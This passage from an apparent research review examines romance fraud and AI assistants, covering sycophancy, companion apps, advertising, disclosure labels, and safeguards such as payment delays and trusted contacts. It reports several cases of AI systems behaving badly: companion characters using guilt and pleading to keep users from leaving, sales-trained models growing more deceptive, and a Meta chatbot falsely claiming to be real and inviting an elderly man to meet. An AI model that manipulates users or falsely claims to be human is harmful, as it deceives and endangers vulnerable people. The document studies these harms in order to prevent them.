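Bhattacharjee and colleagues also looked for the causes of sycophancy. In three collections of human ratings, people only slightly preferred more agreeable answers, and often where agreement was appropriate. Instructions for AI judges could be a more direct cause. When the researchers asked a model to write marking criteria for "social harmony", the criteria rewarded avoiding corrections even when users were wrong. Training a small model on criteria for 20 such values produced about three points more undeserved agreement than training it on criteria for their opposites.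 The researchers chose values likely to have this effect, so the result shows how a developer aiming for kindness could cause sycophancy, but not how often this happens.

Two other tests distinguish the kinds of memory that can lead a model to defer to a user. *PersistBench* (2026) separates stored beliefs, identities and claims of expertise. *OP-Bench* (2026) includes "value-level" sycophancy, which it tests with exaggerated claims based on a user's profile. For example, an assistant might tell a woman who values family duty to lend her brother her savings because the loan fits that value, without asking whether he can repay it.

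Sycophancy in an assistant resembles the agreement and praise that fraudsters use in grooming to prepare a victim for a request. A sycophantic assistant may never ask for anything, but its bad advice can still cause harm.

### Companion apps and goodbyes

Companion apps offer friendship, romance or emotional support from an AI character. Many earn money from advertising, subscriptions or paid extras, so they benefit when people keep talking. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines what happens when users say goodbye.

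Researchers had GPT-4o play a user on six popular apps, exchange four messages with a character and then say it was leaving. They checked 200 replies from each app for attempts to delay the user's exit.

| App | Manipulative replies |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The paper's headline average of 37% leaves out Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation. Including it lowers the average to 31%. The paper's summary also refers to "real farewells", although GPT-4o wrote the users' messages.

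The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Other characters claimed to need the user, demanded an answer, hinted at something the user would miss, or pretended to hold the user back physically. The tactics appeared after only four exchanges, so they didn't depend on a long relationship.

To measure the effect, the researchers had 1,161 adults talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. People who received a neutral reply sent an average of 0.23 further messages and stayed for 16 seconds. Those who read that the chatbot had "one more thing" to say sent 3.6 messages and stayed for 98 seconds. That is about 16 times as many messages, although the paper describes the increase as up to 14 times. The other four tactics led to averages of 0.9 to 1.6 messages.

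These are large relative increases, but they amount to less than a minute and a half of extra conversation. Participants were also talking to an unfamiliar chatbot in a paid study, so the experiment can't show what happens when someone hears such messages every night from a companion they love.

People stayed for reasons other than enjoyment. The "one more thing" message made them curious, more forceful messages made some angry enough to reply, and many answered out of politeness. In about three-quarters of 250 conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, the person said again that they wanted to leave.

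In a further experiment, people read one of these goodbyes and said how they would respond. They were more likely to say they would stop using the app if the chatbot claimed to need them or pretended to physically restrain them. The "one more thing" message did not have this effect, although people rated it more manipulative than a neutral goodbye. A company that measured only time spent and cancellations would therefore have a reason to keep that message, the most effective tactic.

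De Freitas and colleagues don't know whether companies wrote instructions for these replies or the replies emerged from training. Flourish's result shows that a companion app can operate without them, but one app isn't enough to prove that its business model is the reason.

Companion apps can also help people. De Freitas and colleagues cite their earlier research, which found that talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness, largely because people felt heard. A ban on warmth would remove this benefit along with the manipulation, while a neutral goodbye would keep nearly all of the benefit.

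Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, has asked some of the companies about other risks. Its *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps* reported on the protection of children at Character.AI, Chai, Nomi and Chub AI in mid-2025. Nomi and Chub AI had no staff dedicated to safety or moderation. After the notices, Character.AI restricted open-ended chats, Nomi worked on age checks, and Chub AI withdrew from Australia. The published summary of these changes doesn't mention goodbye messages.

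When a companion app pleads with a user not to leave, its messages resemble those sent in the later stages of romance fraud, when offenders use guilt or the promise that only one hurdle remains to keep victims from leaving. A user who closes the app may lose a relationship that matters to them, but unlike a fraud victim, they have no lost money that they might hope to recover by staying in contact.

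### Advertising and sales

A company has a more direct incentive to let its assistant manipulate users when it earns money from what the assistant sells. eSafety cites a 2025 survey by the Family Online Safety Institute in which 81% of young Americans had received advertisements while using chatbots. The figure doesn't show whether the advertisements changed the chatbots' answers.

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models to compete for customers by writing sales messages that appealed to simulated buyers. Sales rose by 6.3% and deceptive marketing by 14.0%, even though the researchers had told the models to stay truthful. When models competed for attention on social media in a similar test, engagement rose by 7.5% and disinformation by 188.6%.

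These percentages describe increases, so they don't show how common deception was. The models also wrote for an audience rather than advising one person over time. An assistant with a value profile could adapt its pitch to each customer, but it might also lose more if a regular user caught it lying. The sponsored-book experiment discussed earlier showed that a chatbot can steer purchases, but there is still little direct evidence on commercial assistants that remember their users.

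Selling corresponds to the stage of a fraud when the victim is asked for money. But a buyer normally receives a real product, can compare prices and may be able to return it. Unlike a fraudster, a lawful seller may want the customer to come back, so it has a reason to limit obvious deception but less reason to avoid subtle steering.

### The Meta chatbot that gave an address

In March 2025, Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old retiree, left home to catch a train to meet "Big sis Billie", a Meta-owned chatbot persona on Facebook Messenger that he took for a woman. Reuters' account, carried by The Express Tribune as *Love, lies, and AI* (2025), describes how the chatbot repeatedly assured him that it was real, invited him to an apartment and gave him an address.

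The persona was a variant of one Meta had created with the celebrity Kendall Jenner. According to Futurism's *Big Sis Billie*, the chatbot first presented itself as Bue's sister, but the conversation soon became flirtatious. Bue suggested slowing down because they hadn't met, and the chatbot proposed meeting in person. When he asked whether it was real, it said it was real and was blushing because of him.

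On the way to the train, Bue fell near a car park in New Brunswick, New Jersey, and injured his head and neck. He died on 28 March after three days on life support. (Futurism dates the journey to 28 March, which doesn't fit with the three days in hospital.) RNZ (2025) reported that Meta declined to comment on his death or explain why it allowed chatbots to tell users they were real people.

The case shows that a large company's chatbot could make the central false claim of a romance fraud without a criminal running it, but the cause is unclear. The invitation might have come from the persona's instructions, from training that favoured engaging replies, or from the model continuing a flirtatious story.

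The chatbot could also mislead someone looking for the usual warning signs of fraud. Fraudsters usually avoid meeting in person, but the chatbot offered an address and a door code, which would normally suggest that the person was genuine.

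## Warnings, education and AI disclosure

Teaching people about fraud is cheap, and short lessons can help them recognise a scam for a few weeks. But researchers have mostly tested people on offers from strangers, whereas victims of romance fraud have to apply the lesson to someone they trust. Laws that require chatbots to disclose that they are AI depend on a similar assumption, that people will be more careful once they know.

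### Lessons and practice

Burke, Kieffer and colleagues (2021), in *Can Educational Interventions Reduce Susceptibility to Financial Fraud?*, tested a three-minute video and a text with the same content in an experiment with 1,976 American adults. Both versions explained five sales techniques, including promises of huge returns and claims that many similar people had already invested. Participants then rated how likely they would be to invest in two fraudulent offers and one genuine one if they had the money.

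People who had received no lesson gave the frauds an average of 5.41 on a scale from 1 to 10, slightly more than the 5.14 they gave the genuine offer. The video lesson lowered the average for the frauds to 3.21, and the text lesson lowered it to 3.03. Scores for the genuine offer also fell, but only to 4.80 with the video and 4.51 with the text. The lessons made people somewhat more distrustful of the genuine offer, but far more distrustful of the frauds.

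Six months later, a single lesson no longer had any detectable effect. Participants who had also received the other version of the lesson as a reminder after three months rated the frauds at 5.2, compared with 5.8 among people with no lesson. They were no warier of genuine offers than anyone else. The 0.6-point difference in fraud ratings was only about a quarter of the original effect, and these participants still found the frauds more attractive than the genuine offers.

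The reminder mainly helped people who scored higher on tests of reasoning and financial knowledge. Among the third with the lowest reasoning scores, those who had only read the text became less likely to expect the frauds to lose money. So a written warning could do harm if people remember the offer better than the lesson.

Practice at spotting scams seems to work better than reading advice about them. *People Can Spot a Scam After Seeing Fakes*, from the Center for Retirement Research at Boston College, describes an experiment by Clifford Robb and Stephen Wendel with more than 1,000 people. One group sorted genuine emails from simulated scams and received feedback after each one. The exercise took less than five minutes. Days later, this group was better at recognising scams, while people who had only read advice were not.

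Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, tested the same idea on romance fraud. In the trial, reported in *Love, Lies and Learning in Online Dating* (Tattan-Birch, Campbell and colleagues, 2026), 4,201 British adults either played a dating game with feedback, read advice about scams, or read about something unrelated. They all then replied to messages in a simulated dating app.

| Group | Scam messages handled correctly, at once | After four weeks | Encouraging replies to honest messages |
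|---|---|---|---|
| Game | 85% | 75% | 51% |
| Written advice | 76% | 71% | 46% |
| Unrelated information | 60% | 70% | 37% |

The game's advantage over unrelated information fell from 25 percentage points to five. Half of that drop came from the comparison group, which improved by ten points, perhaps because the first test gave them practice. The game also made people friendlier to honest matches, which suggests that it taught them to tell honest matches from fraudulent ones.

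Other training has only made people more suspicious. In *Spot the Scam* (2026), younger and older adults labelled more emails as scams after a lesson but were no better at distinguishing scams from genuine emails. Suppose someone flags 60% of scams and 10% of genuine emails before a lesson, then 70% and 16% afterwards. By the standard measure of sensitivity, that person is no better at telling the two apart and is just more likely to suspect any email. This added suspicion can still prevent losses, but researchers who count only the scams people catch would mistake it for skill.

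Language models can now play the scammer in such exercises. *ScamPilot* (Hoffman, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which one AI agent tries to defraud another while the user advises the intended victim. In a trial with 150 people, those who gave advice and also answered quiz questions recognised scams 8% better than a control group. The researchers found no significant loss of accuracy on honest conversations, but each of the four groups had fewer than 40 people, so they could easily have missed one. *Experiencer, Helper, or Observer* (2026) reports that a similar role-play exercise helped older adults identify signs of fraud. It advises caution because a model may produce unexpected output that harms the trainee.

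### Trials with real and staged scams

*Do Awareness Campaigns Reduce Financial Fraud?* (Jensen, Gerlings and Ferwerda, 2024) used actual fraud cases at Spar Nord, a Danish bank, rather than answers about imaginary investments, which can't show whether people lose less money. In September 2020, the bank sent a warning through its online portal, mainly to customers over 40. The researchers compared fraud cases among older and younger customers for six months before and after the warning and found no significant effect.

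The result is weak evidence about romance fraud, which accounted for only 11 of the 247 cases. The message concerned callers who impersonate the police or a bank, and customers may not have read it. One of the bank's fraud experts also pointed out that it was odd for a bank to tell customers not to trust people who claim to be from a bank.

Warnings aimed at previous victims have worked better. Scheibe and colleagues studied 895 people whom the US Postal Inspection Service had identified as fraud victims. Volunteers phoned them and either warned them about a scam or asked what they liked on television. Two or four weeks later, a researcher called with a staged scam. The Stanford Center on Longevity's *Forewarning Reduces Fraud Susceptibility in Vulnerable Consumers* reports that the caller offered help with a government grant for a $279 fee and asked people to accept a package containing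 an invoice.

People who had received a warning were less likely to agree without hesitation to receive an invoice, which is a smaller step than paying it. A warning about the same scam produced more flat refusals, but it worked after two weeks and not after four. A warning about a different scam still worked after four weeks, though it tended to make people accept sceptically instead of refusing.

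The best evidence of a change in behaviour comes from a trial with 2,253 victims of mail fraud, reported in *Calling All Fraud Fighters!* (Langton, DeLiema and colleagues, 2026). Some received letters that addressed the reasons people respond to scams and encouraged them to resist and report them. The researchers then observed who responded to real mail scams over the next four months. The letters reduced the share of people who became victims again by five percentage points. This is a useful result for a cheap measure, although the trial counted responses rather than money lost.

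These victims were dealing with new approaches from strangers, but someone already in a romance fraud would have to accept that the warning applies to their partner.

### Jean Booth

Jean Booth knew that scammers used dating sites before she met "Donnie", who claimed to be a paratrooper with a young daughter. *‘I want to cry, I want to vomit’* (Linderman, 2026) tells her story for the Associated Press, which followed her for a year and reviewed more than 10,000 messages. Booth was 43, recently divorced and newly unemployed. She gave him more than $90,000 in 237 days, although they never met or spoke on the phone.

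Before Booth looked for evidence, Donnie had told her that he was in special operations and had to be careful about what he revealed online. A friend of hers who worked in information security later ran a background check and found almost nothing. The lack of records would normally be a reason for suspicion, but Booth was relieved because it matched his story.

In February 2025 the scammer asked Booth for money, claiming that his daughter's nanny was threatening to abandon the child. Booth recognised the scam. She told him that he had done everything people had warned her about, and that "part of me knew the whole time". He berated her for two days for doubting him and demanded an apology. Booth thought that trust was an integral part of love and that she owed it to him, so he was able to make following the warning feel like a betrayal of her own values. She apologised and sent $7,800.

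A warning can change how likely someone thinks fraud is without changing how much they want the relationship to be real. Booth accepted that her friends might be right, but wondered whether she was about to lose the love of her life. Ally Armeson, who runs FightCybercrime.org and has worked with 880 victims, compares their situation to a prison in a desert, where they can see the bars but what lies outside seems worse. By late April Booth also had a practical reason to hope, because Donnie had promised her a home and without it she would have nowhere to live from 1 May.

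Booth's shame also helped him. She told him it was hard to hear everyone in her life call her stupid for loving someone she had met online. He reminded her that the same people had supported her unhappy marriage, and she began to avoid them. She later joined a support group and reported him to the police without telling him, and she kept texting him goodnight.

Better evidence didn't end the relationship either. Booth paid for a more thorough image search and found that Donnie's photographs belonged to a married man. Donnie claimed that someone was misusing his pictures, and she sent another $9,000. On 26 April she drove to an address he had once given her for a cash transfer and met Elizabeth, who believed that Donnie was her boyfriend. Elizabeth had been passing on Booth's money without knowing where it came from. The two women compared notes for several days, but when Elizabeth stopped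 replying, Booth wondered whether she was really a victim. The payments Linderman lists up to their meeting total less than $50,000, so Booth apparently sent more than $40,000 afterwards.

One case can't show how often warnings fail, and reporters rarely cover people who leave after the first warning. But other research points to the victim's state of mind. *Mental States*, an interview study of mobile scams, concludes that the scam reinforces the emotions and biases that make people comply. *Effective forewarning requires central route processing* argues that warnings work when people think carefully about the arguments. Thinking carefully is difficult for someone who believes that a child is in danger and that asking questions will end the relationship.

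### Telling users that they are talking to an AI

For an assistant, the nearest equivalent to a fraud warning is a notice that the user is talking to an AI. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required chatbot providers to make sure users know this. WUWM (2026), a public radio station in Milwaukee, reports that New York and California want companies to add reminders that companion chatbots are not real.

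A fraudster can ignore a rule requiring AI disclosure and instruct an agent to deny being an AI, as Gressel and colleagues instructed theirs in an experiment. Disclosure notices are more relevant to lawful companies, but they do little to make an AI less persuasive.

In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans a message GPT-4o had written about a public policy. Some participants were told that an expert AI had written it, others that a human expert had, and the rest saw no label. The messages moved opinions by an average of 9.74 points out of 100. Nearly 95% of people who saw the AI label believed it, but the label made no significant difference to how far they changed their minds.

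In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) tested a label in live conversations. They had 1,500 British adults discuss a policy with a chatbot instructed to persuade them without revealing this aim. The chatbot moved opinions by 12.6 points without a label and by 13.1 points with a prominent one. The trial was large enough to rule out the label having an effect of more than 3.7 points in either direction.

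The label may have failed because it gave people no new information. In every group, 98–99% knew they had talked to an AI, and almost 30% of those who saw no label falsely remembered one. This can't explain the earlier result from Gallegos and colleagues, where only 31% of the people who read an unlabelled message thought an AI had written it. The label in that study must have informed many readers without making them more sceptical. They may have judged the arguments on their merits.

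Labels seem to matter more for emotional closeness. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026) ran two studies in which 492 people had text conversations designed to build closeness. In emotional conversations, the AI created more closeness than human partners did, but only when participants believed a label saying it was human. Labelling the AI as an AI would therefore remove an advantage that romance fraudsters gain from automation.

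Disclosing that a conversational agent is an AI won't necessarily prevent attachment. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), researchers adjusted how strongly a model sought a relationship with its users. More relationship-seeking versions increased attachment, even though the questions referred openly to "the AI". Attachment peaked at a moderate setting. People became more attached while finding the conversations less enjoyable.

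Many users of companion apps already know they are talking to a chatbot. *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* (2026) describes "dual consciousness", in which someone knows that a chatbot can't care about them but still feels connected to it. It also cites research in which most of the Soulmate users studied described the app's closure as a death. Booth was in a similar position, since she knew "somewhere in the back of her mind" that Donnie didn't exist.

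Repeating the notice might hurt such users. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarises an opinion paper by public health researcher Linnea Laestadius and media and information professor Celeste Campos-Castillo. They argue that reminders could increase distress in people who are already isolated, and that reminders are unlikely to reduce the risks much for someone who deliberately sought out a chatbot. This is an argument rather than a trial result. Michigan State University (2026) reports that the two researchers want studies of how reminders affect emotional dependence and how best to word the reminders.

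### Disclosing the purpose

A user who knows that an assistant is an AI may still not know who pays for its recommendations, what it is trying to achieve or what it has stored about them. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested the effect of disclosing what a chatbot is trying to achieve. A third group in their experiment saw the AI label and the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to conceal its aim. The chatbot moved opinions in that group by 6.3 points, about half as much as in the other groups.

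People who saw the instructions argued back more and found the conversation more manipulative than people who saw no notice, but they were not significantly angrier. They didn't leave early, and they wrote slightly more messages. The researchers can't tell which part of the notice worked. It may have been the order to conceal the aim, which an ordinary company's instructions might not contain. The effect could also fade if people saw similar notices every day, as often happens with security warnings.

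Evidence on disclosing an AI's use of personal information is weaker. In *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), a chatbot adapted its conversation to signals from people's bodies. When the researchers revealed this, people rated the chatbot as less persuasive, but the direction of their attitude change stayed the same. Because the researchers always revealed it halfway through the session, the lower ratings could also reflect boredom or fatigue.

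European rules on political advertising offer a possible model for AI disclosure. Advertisers must name the sponsor, and if they use personal data to target people, they must explain the main criteria and the reasoning behind them. The rules don't cover chatbots, but Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest applying the same approach to AI persuasion. Suppose an assistant recommends an Islamic investment fund to a Muslim user. Under such a rule, the operator might have to disclose that it earns a commission on the fund, that its instructions to the assistant favour the fund, and that the assistant mentioned faith because of a note it saved in March. The user could then ask what the assistant would recommend without the commission.

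Few companies are likely to volunteer this, because people who saw the chatbot's instructions found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it. A company could also describe its purpose misleadingly, so Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want disclosures to be binding and open to audit. Even an honest company may have nothing to disclose if the manipulation arose from training, because no instruction would mention it. In that case, it would be more useful to disclose what the training rewarded, such as approval or time spent.

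### Asking an assistant for a second opinion

Someone too ashamed to ask a friend about a new partner might instead ask an assistant, which is available at any hour and unlikely to call them stupid. Whether it helps depends on how accurate its advice is and whether a trusting victim listens.

In *SCRIPTMIND* (2026), people followed simulated scam calls, and some of them received warnings from a language model. In the later stages, those who received the model's warnings were more suspicious than the other groups. But the researchers had told everyone that each call might be fraudulent, so participants were already wary, and the experiment can't show whether the warnings would have worked on someone like Booth.

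*Anticipate, Simulate, Reason (ASR)* (2025) describes a test with four scam conversations and four honest ones, including romantic examples. The AI adviser gave a prediction of what the other person would write next and a score for the risk of a scam, but the researchers based the predictions on the real replies and set the scores by hand, knowing which conversations were scams. The test therefore measures how people respond to a perfect adviser, whereas a real one would make mistakes.

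Some of those mistakes could reassure a victim. *The Romance Scam That Fooled Google and AI* (Collier, 2026) discusses a US federal case against a man accused of posing as a wealthy American football player. A company blog about an accusation is weak evidence that an assistant vouched for him, but it could happen, because an assistant that searches the web can repeat a false identity it finds there or treat a lack of complaints as a good sign. Booth's first image searches also found nothing alarming, months before a more thorough one identified the man in the photographs.

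Memory could make false reassurance more likely. Bensal and colleagues found that memory notes often preserved a user's mistaken belief but left out the assistant's correction. If Booth had spent weeks telling an assistant about her boyfriend in special operations, its notes might have recorded her account of him as fact. Jain and colleagues found that several models were less likely to tell people they were in the wrong when given a profile of them. Given both results, it may help to ask in a new conversation with memory turned off and to describe the situation as if it were happening to someone else.

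A victim who asks an assistant "Why might a soldier have no online profile?" may get excuses that the fraudster would otherwise have to invent. The victim would learn more by asking what evidence would show that the soldier was lying, and then checking that evidence with someone who has never spoken to him.

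## Payment delays, trusted contacts and liability

Some protections don't rely on the victim's judgement at the moment of payment, so they could help people like Jean Booth, who kept paying after she had recognised the scam. A bank can hold the money, another person can step in, or the law can make a company bear the loss. Most of these measures act on a payment, but an assistant may influence its user without handling any money.

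### Delaying and blocking payments

British banks normally have to process or refuse a payment by the end of the next business day. Since 30 October 2024, they have been able to take longer if, by that deadline, they have reasonable grounds to suspect that someone is defrauding the customer. Regulation Tomorrow's *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024) explains that a bank can delay a payment only if it needs time to contact the customer or another relevant person, and only for as long as necessary. The UK government's *New powers for banks to combat fraudsters* gives the limit as an extra 72 hours and cites romance scams as one reason for the change.

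Singapore gives its police a stronger power. Under the Protection from Scams Act, which took effect on 1 July 2025, they can order banks to restrict the accounts and credit of someone they reasonably believe will send money to a scammer (Ministry of Home Affairs, *Commencement of the Protection From Scams Act*, 2025). The person can appeal to the Commissioner of Police, but the order stays in force during the appeal and the Commissioner's decision is final (Rahmat Lim & Partners, *Framework for restriction orders under Protection from Scams Act 2025*).

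US brokers can pause payments and trades for older or impaired customers under the rules of FINRA, which regulates brokerage firms. FINRA (2026) has also proposed a shorter pause, or "speed bump," for customers of any age. It filed the proposal with the SEC in August, and comments were due by the end of September, according to FINRA's *SEC Greenlights Rule Change on Bulk Investment Adviser Orders Approval* (2026).

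| Power | Who decides | Whom it covers | Longest delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK payment delay | Bank or payment firm | Any customer | 72 hours beyond the usual deadline |
| Singapore restriction order | Police | Anyone likely to pay a scammer | 30 days, with up to five extensions |
| US hold, current rule | Broker | Customers aged 65 or over, or with an impairment | 55 business days, or longer if an authority asks |
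| US "speed bump", proposed | Broker | Customers of any age | 10 business days |

Evidence on how well these powers work is mostly examples and counts. In a 2020 review, FINRA described a hold that stopped an older investor from losing $60,000 in a romance scam. But 53% of firms that had used holds had been unable to resolve a matter within 25 business days, which was then the limit, often because an official body was still considering the case. Some customers also ignored the firm's questions or didn't believe anyone was exploiting them.

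Singapore's police had issued only 12 restriction orders by 15 February 2026, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Restriction orders issued under Protection from Scams Act 2025* (2026). Nine were still in force. Police had lifted one because the person no longer seemed to be at risk. The other two had reached the maximum number of extensions, so those people regained control of their accounts even if they still believed the scammer.

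A delay also gives the fraudster more time to wear the victim down, as Donnie did with Booth, so someone has to use that time to reach the victim. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 26-02* describes the purpose of a short pause as talking to the customer away from the fraudster's influence.

The romance fraud cases the FCA reviewed show how much this conversation matters. One customer tried to send five fairly small payments to the same new recipient in a day, and the bank held the last two until a member of staff had looked into them, which prevented further losses. A second customer told staff that a partner in the military could accept only cryptocurrency in Iraq. Staff had screenshots of the couple's messages but failed to recognise the fraud in four interventions. A different firm made 11 calls over six weeks to help one victim break away from the fraudster.

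### A pause before an agent acts

An assistant that can spend a user's money could have a similar delay. OpenAI trained its Operator agent, released in January 2025, to ask for approval before placing an order and to refuse some sensitive tasks, including banking transactions. Asking for approval protects people from an agent's mistakes, but a victim who believes the scammer's story will approve the payment, whereas a compulsory delay would apply even after the victim approved it.

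The developer would have to decide which acts trigger the wait. Large transfers, new loans and cryptocurrency purchases are good candidates because they are usually expensive or impossible to undo. The software that makes the payment should enforce the wait, so that the assistant can't waive it even if a fraudster's message or its own reasoning persuades it to. The software should also add up payments to the same recipient. One victim in the FCA's review lost more than £72,000 in a year through 403 payments, an average of about £179 each. A limit applied to each payment separately might never have caught them.

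Such a pause protects only money that passes through the assistant. Some victims in the FCA's review opened accounts at other firms, and a user annoyed by the pause could go to the bank directly. A fraudster who runs the agent would leave the pause out. The pause is most useful when the victim's own assistant handles payments that a fraudster has requested, or when a lawful company's assistant recommends an expensive product.

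Even a justified delay can have disadvantages for customers. FINRA accepts that they may miss investment opportunities and may feel that a hold intrudes on their autonomy. A trade group for smaller securities firms warned that long holds could lock older people out of their accounts (InvestmentNews, *American Securities Association urges tweaks to FINRA elder‑fraud proposal*, 2026). In Singapore, 10 of the 12 people under restriction orders had to ask the police for money for daily expenses. The police approved every request, but the government has decided not to prioritise gentler restrictions, such as spending limits, because banks would need to make major changes to their systems.

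The objection is weaker if users choose the rule themselves before they meet a fraudster. Someone could tell an assistant to wait three days before sending more than $1,000 to a new recipient. The fraudster might persuade them to cancel the rule, so cancelling it should also take three days. Gambling companies in Britain already let customers lower a deposit limit immediately but make them wait at least 24 hours to raise it.

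People who never set such a rule would still need a default, and a short delay is easier to justify than a block lasting months. Police in Singapore act under a law that allows appeals, and a software company that froze a customer's money on its own judgement would have much less authority. It should at least explain what would release the payment. Which?, a British consumer group, wanted banks' explanations to be more useful to customers whose payments are on hold.

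### Trusted contacts

American brokers must make reasonable efforts to get the name of a trusted contact when someone opens an account. The firm can call this person if it suspects exploitation or can't reach the customer, but the contact can't trade or make decisions for the customer. In a 2024 survey that FINRA cites, 42% of investors said they had authorised a trusted contact, up from 38% in 2021. Among those who hadn't, 81% didn't remember being asked to, and 49% said they would be willing to. These figures suggest that many people lack a trusted contact only because nobody has asked them to name one, though they don't measure whether having one prevents losses.

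In one case in the FCA's review, a victim's father told the local branch about the fraud and the victim's vulnerabilities, and the bank took no action. The fraud went on for nearly 18 months and cost £121,000. Firms in other cases were also reluctant to act on relatives' reports because the customer had not given permission. The FCA says firms may sometimes need to talk to a relative without formal permission, but lack of permission would not have been an obstacle if the customer had named the relative as a contact in advance.

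Some customers don't want their family involved. SIFMA (2026), a trade association for American securities firms, objected to a proposal that would require firms to notify trusted contacts about suspected fraud even when the customer shows no sign of vulnerability, and wanted firms to decide for themselves. This seems reasonable for a 40-year-old who can deal with a warning alone, but it would also remove the requirement for people like Booth, who was 43 and had no obvious impairment.

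The contact may also be the person exploiting the victim. FINRA lets a firm avoid notifying anyone it believes to be involved.

A trusted-contact feature for an assistant would be simple to build but hard to design well. OpenAI's parental controls, introduced in September 2025, are a partial precedent because they can alert a parent when a teenager shows signs of acute distress. A version for fraud would let adults choose a contact, decide what would trigger a message and read its wording in advance.

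An assistant's message to a trusted contact should disclose as little as possible, because the assistant may know far more about the user than a broker does. "Please ring your sister about a payment" could be enough. A summary of the user's conversations might reveal an affair, an illness or a loss of faith that she has told nobody else about.

To guard against affinity fraud, the assistant could suggest naming someone from outside the user's church or profession.

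Fraudsters who isolate their victims would also try to get the trusted contact removed. The assistant could tell the contact about the removal, but this could endanger a user whose contact is a controlling partner. Since no single setting suits both fraud victims and users with controlling partners, users could decide when they name a contact whether the assistant would tell that person about a removal, although someone already living with a controlling partner might not be free to choose.

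### Trained bank staff

Bank staff can notice a frightened customer or an odd explanation that software might miss. AARP, an American organisation for older people, developed an online course called BankSafe to help bank staff recognise exploitation and intervene. AARP and Virginia Tech tested the course for six months at about 500 branches in 11 states.

Trained employees stopped nearly $1 million from leaving older customers' accounts, compared with $54,384 for untrained employees, according to Next Avenue's *The Elder Fraud Prevention Program That Works*. AARP's *Bank tellers prevent financial fraud* puts the savings at $865 per trained employee and $70 per untrained one. One customer who nearly lost $500,000 accounts for about half of the trained group's total. Without that case, trained employees would have saved roughly $430 each, still about six times as much as untrained employees.

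The result is encouraging, but stopping a payment doesn't always save the money, because the customer may send it through another bank. A full assessment of the course would also need to count the legitimate payments that trained staff delayed. The result may also be more relevant to theft within families than to romance fraud, since a family member was responsible in 70% of the cases where staff saved money.

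A bank employee can talk to a worried customer in private, but an AI company has no branches, and its staff couldn't speak to every user whose conversation looked suspicious. The company could train a small team to handle the most serious cases, and have the assistant put other users in touch with their bank or a fraud charity. The team would need the authority to stop the assistant from helping with a payment, since advice alone would leave the decision with the victim.

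### Letters to possible victims

In Project Sunbird, police and consumer protection officials in Western Australia looked for victims who hadn't reported anything by examining records of money sent to Benin, Ghana, Nigeria, Sierra Leone and Togo. WA ScamNet's *Operation/Project Sunbird* describes how officials excluded transfers that seemed to be for business or family, then wrote to the remaining senders to say they were probably caught up in a fraud. People who kept sending money received a second, more detailed letter. *Using financial intelligence to target online fraud victimisation* discusses Sunbird alongside similar work by police in South Australia.

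Officials sent 1,969 first letters between March 2013 and July 2014, and about 66% of recipients stopped sending money, according to The Conversation's *How to tackle cyber crime before people even know they're a victim*. WA ScamNet's *Scam Review 15* puts the share at 72% for 2014–15 and 64% for the year before.

These figures probably overstate the effect. Sunbird officials had no comparison group, and some recipients would have run out of money or left the fraudster anyway. The QUT Crime and Justice Research Centre adds that the evaluation followed people for only three months and covered only the five African countries. Fraudsters were already asking victims to send money to Asia or to bank accounts in Australia, and officials would have counted a victim who switched to those destinations as a success.

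According to WA ScamNet, reported romance fraud losses in the state also fell, from A$10.9 million in 2014 to A$4.9 million in 2015. The letters may have contributed, but a few very large cases can change such a total considerably.

These letters referred to something the recipient had done, unlike the Danish bank's general warning, which had no detectable effect. An AI provider could copy this by checking whole conversations for signs of fraud and then emailing the user. The detectors that follow a conversation from beginning to end could do the checking, but nobody seems to have tested them together with emails on real victims. According to *APP Fraud report 2025* (2025), romance scam victims make about ten payments before they or their bank realise what is happening, twice as many as five years earlier. A warning after the second or third payment could therefore still prevent most of the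 loss.

False alarms would be a serious problem because genuine courtships far outnumber frauds. Sunbird reduced false alarms by excluding transfers to family, but this meant guessing who had relatives in Africa, and someone with family in Ghana can also fall for a romance fraud. An assistant that used its profile of users' values to decide whom to warn could make a similar mistake, such as treating devout users as gullible.

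Checking conversations for fraud would also expose very private messages to software, and perhaps to staff. Running the detector on the user's own device would reduce the intrusion, and users could choose whether to turn it on. If a fraudster is using a provider's model to run personas, the provider can close the fraudster's account but may have no way to contact the people the personas were talking to.

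### Reimbursement in Britain

Banks have more reason to stop fraud if they have to pay for it. Since October 2024, British banks and payment firms have had to reimburse most people who are tricked into sending a domestic transfer, a type of fraud known as an authorised push payment (APP) scam. The limit is £85,000 per claim, and the firms that sent and received the money each pay half. They can deduct up to £100 and refuse customers who took too little care, though they must make allowances for vulnerable customers.

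Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) found that losses on the main payment system were about 21% lower in the policies' first year than in 2023, a fall of £73 million a year. The share of losses that victims got back rose from 54% to 65%. The Payment Systems Regulator's higher figure, 88% for the first 18 months, covers only claims that qualified for reimbursement.

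The evaluation compares periods before and after the rule, which applied to every firm at once, so it can't prove that the rule caused the fall. The five firms that had received the most fraud relative to their size reduced their rates by 52–94%, while none of the five with the lowest rates reduced theirs by more than 23%. This supports the view that the rule caused the fall, because the firms with the most to lose improved the most. But unusually high rates also tend to fall by chance, so the pattern isn't conclusive.

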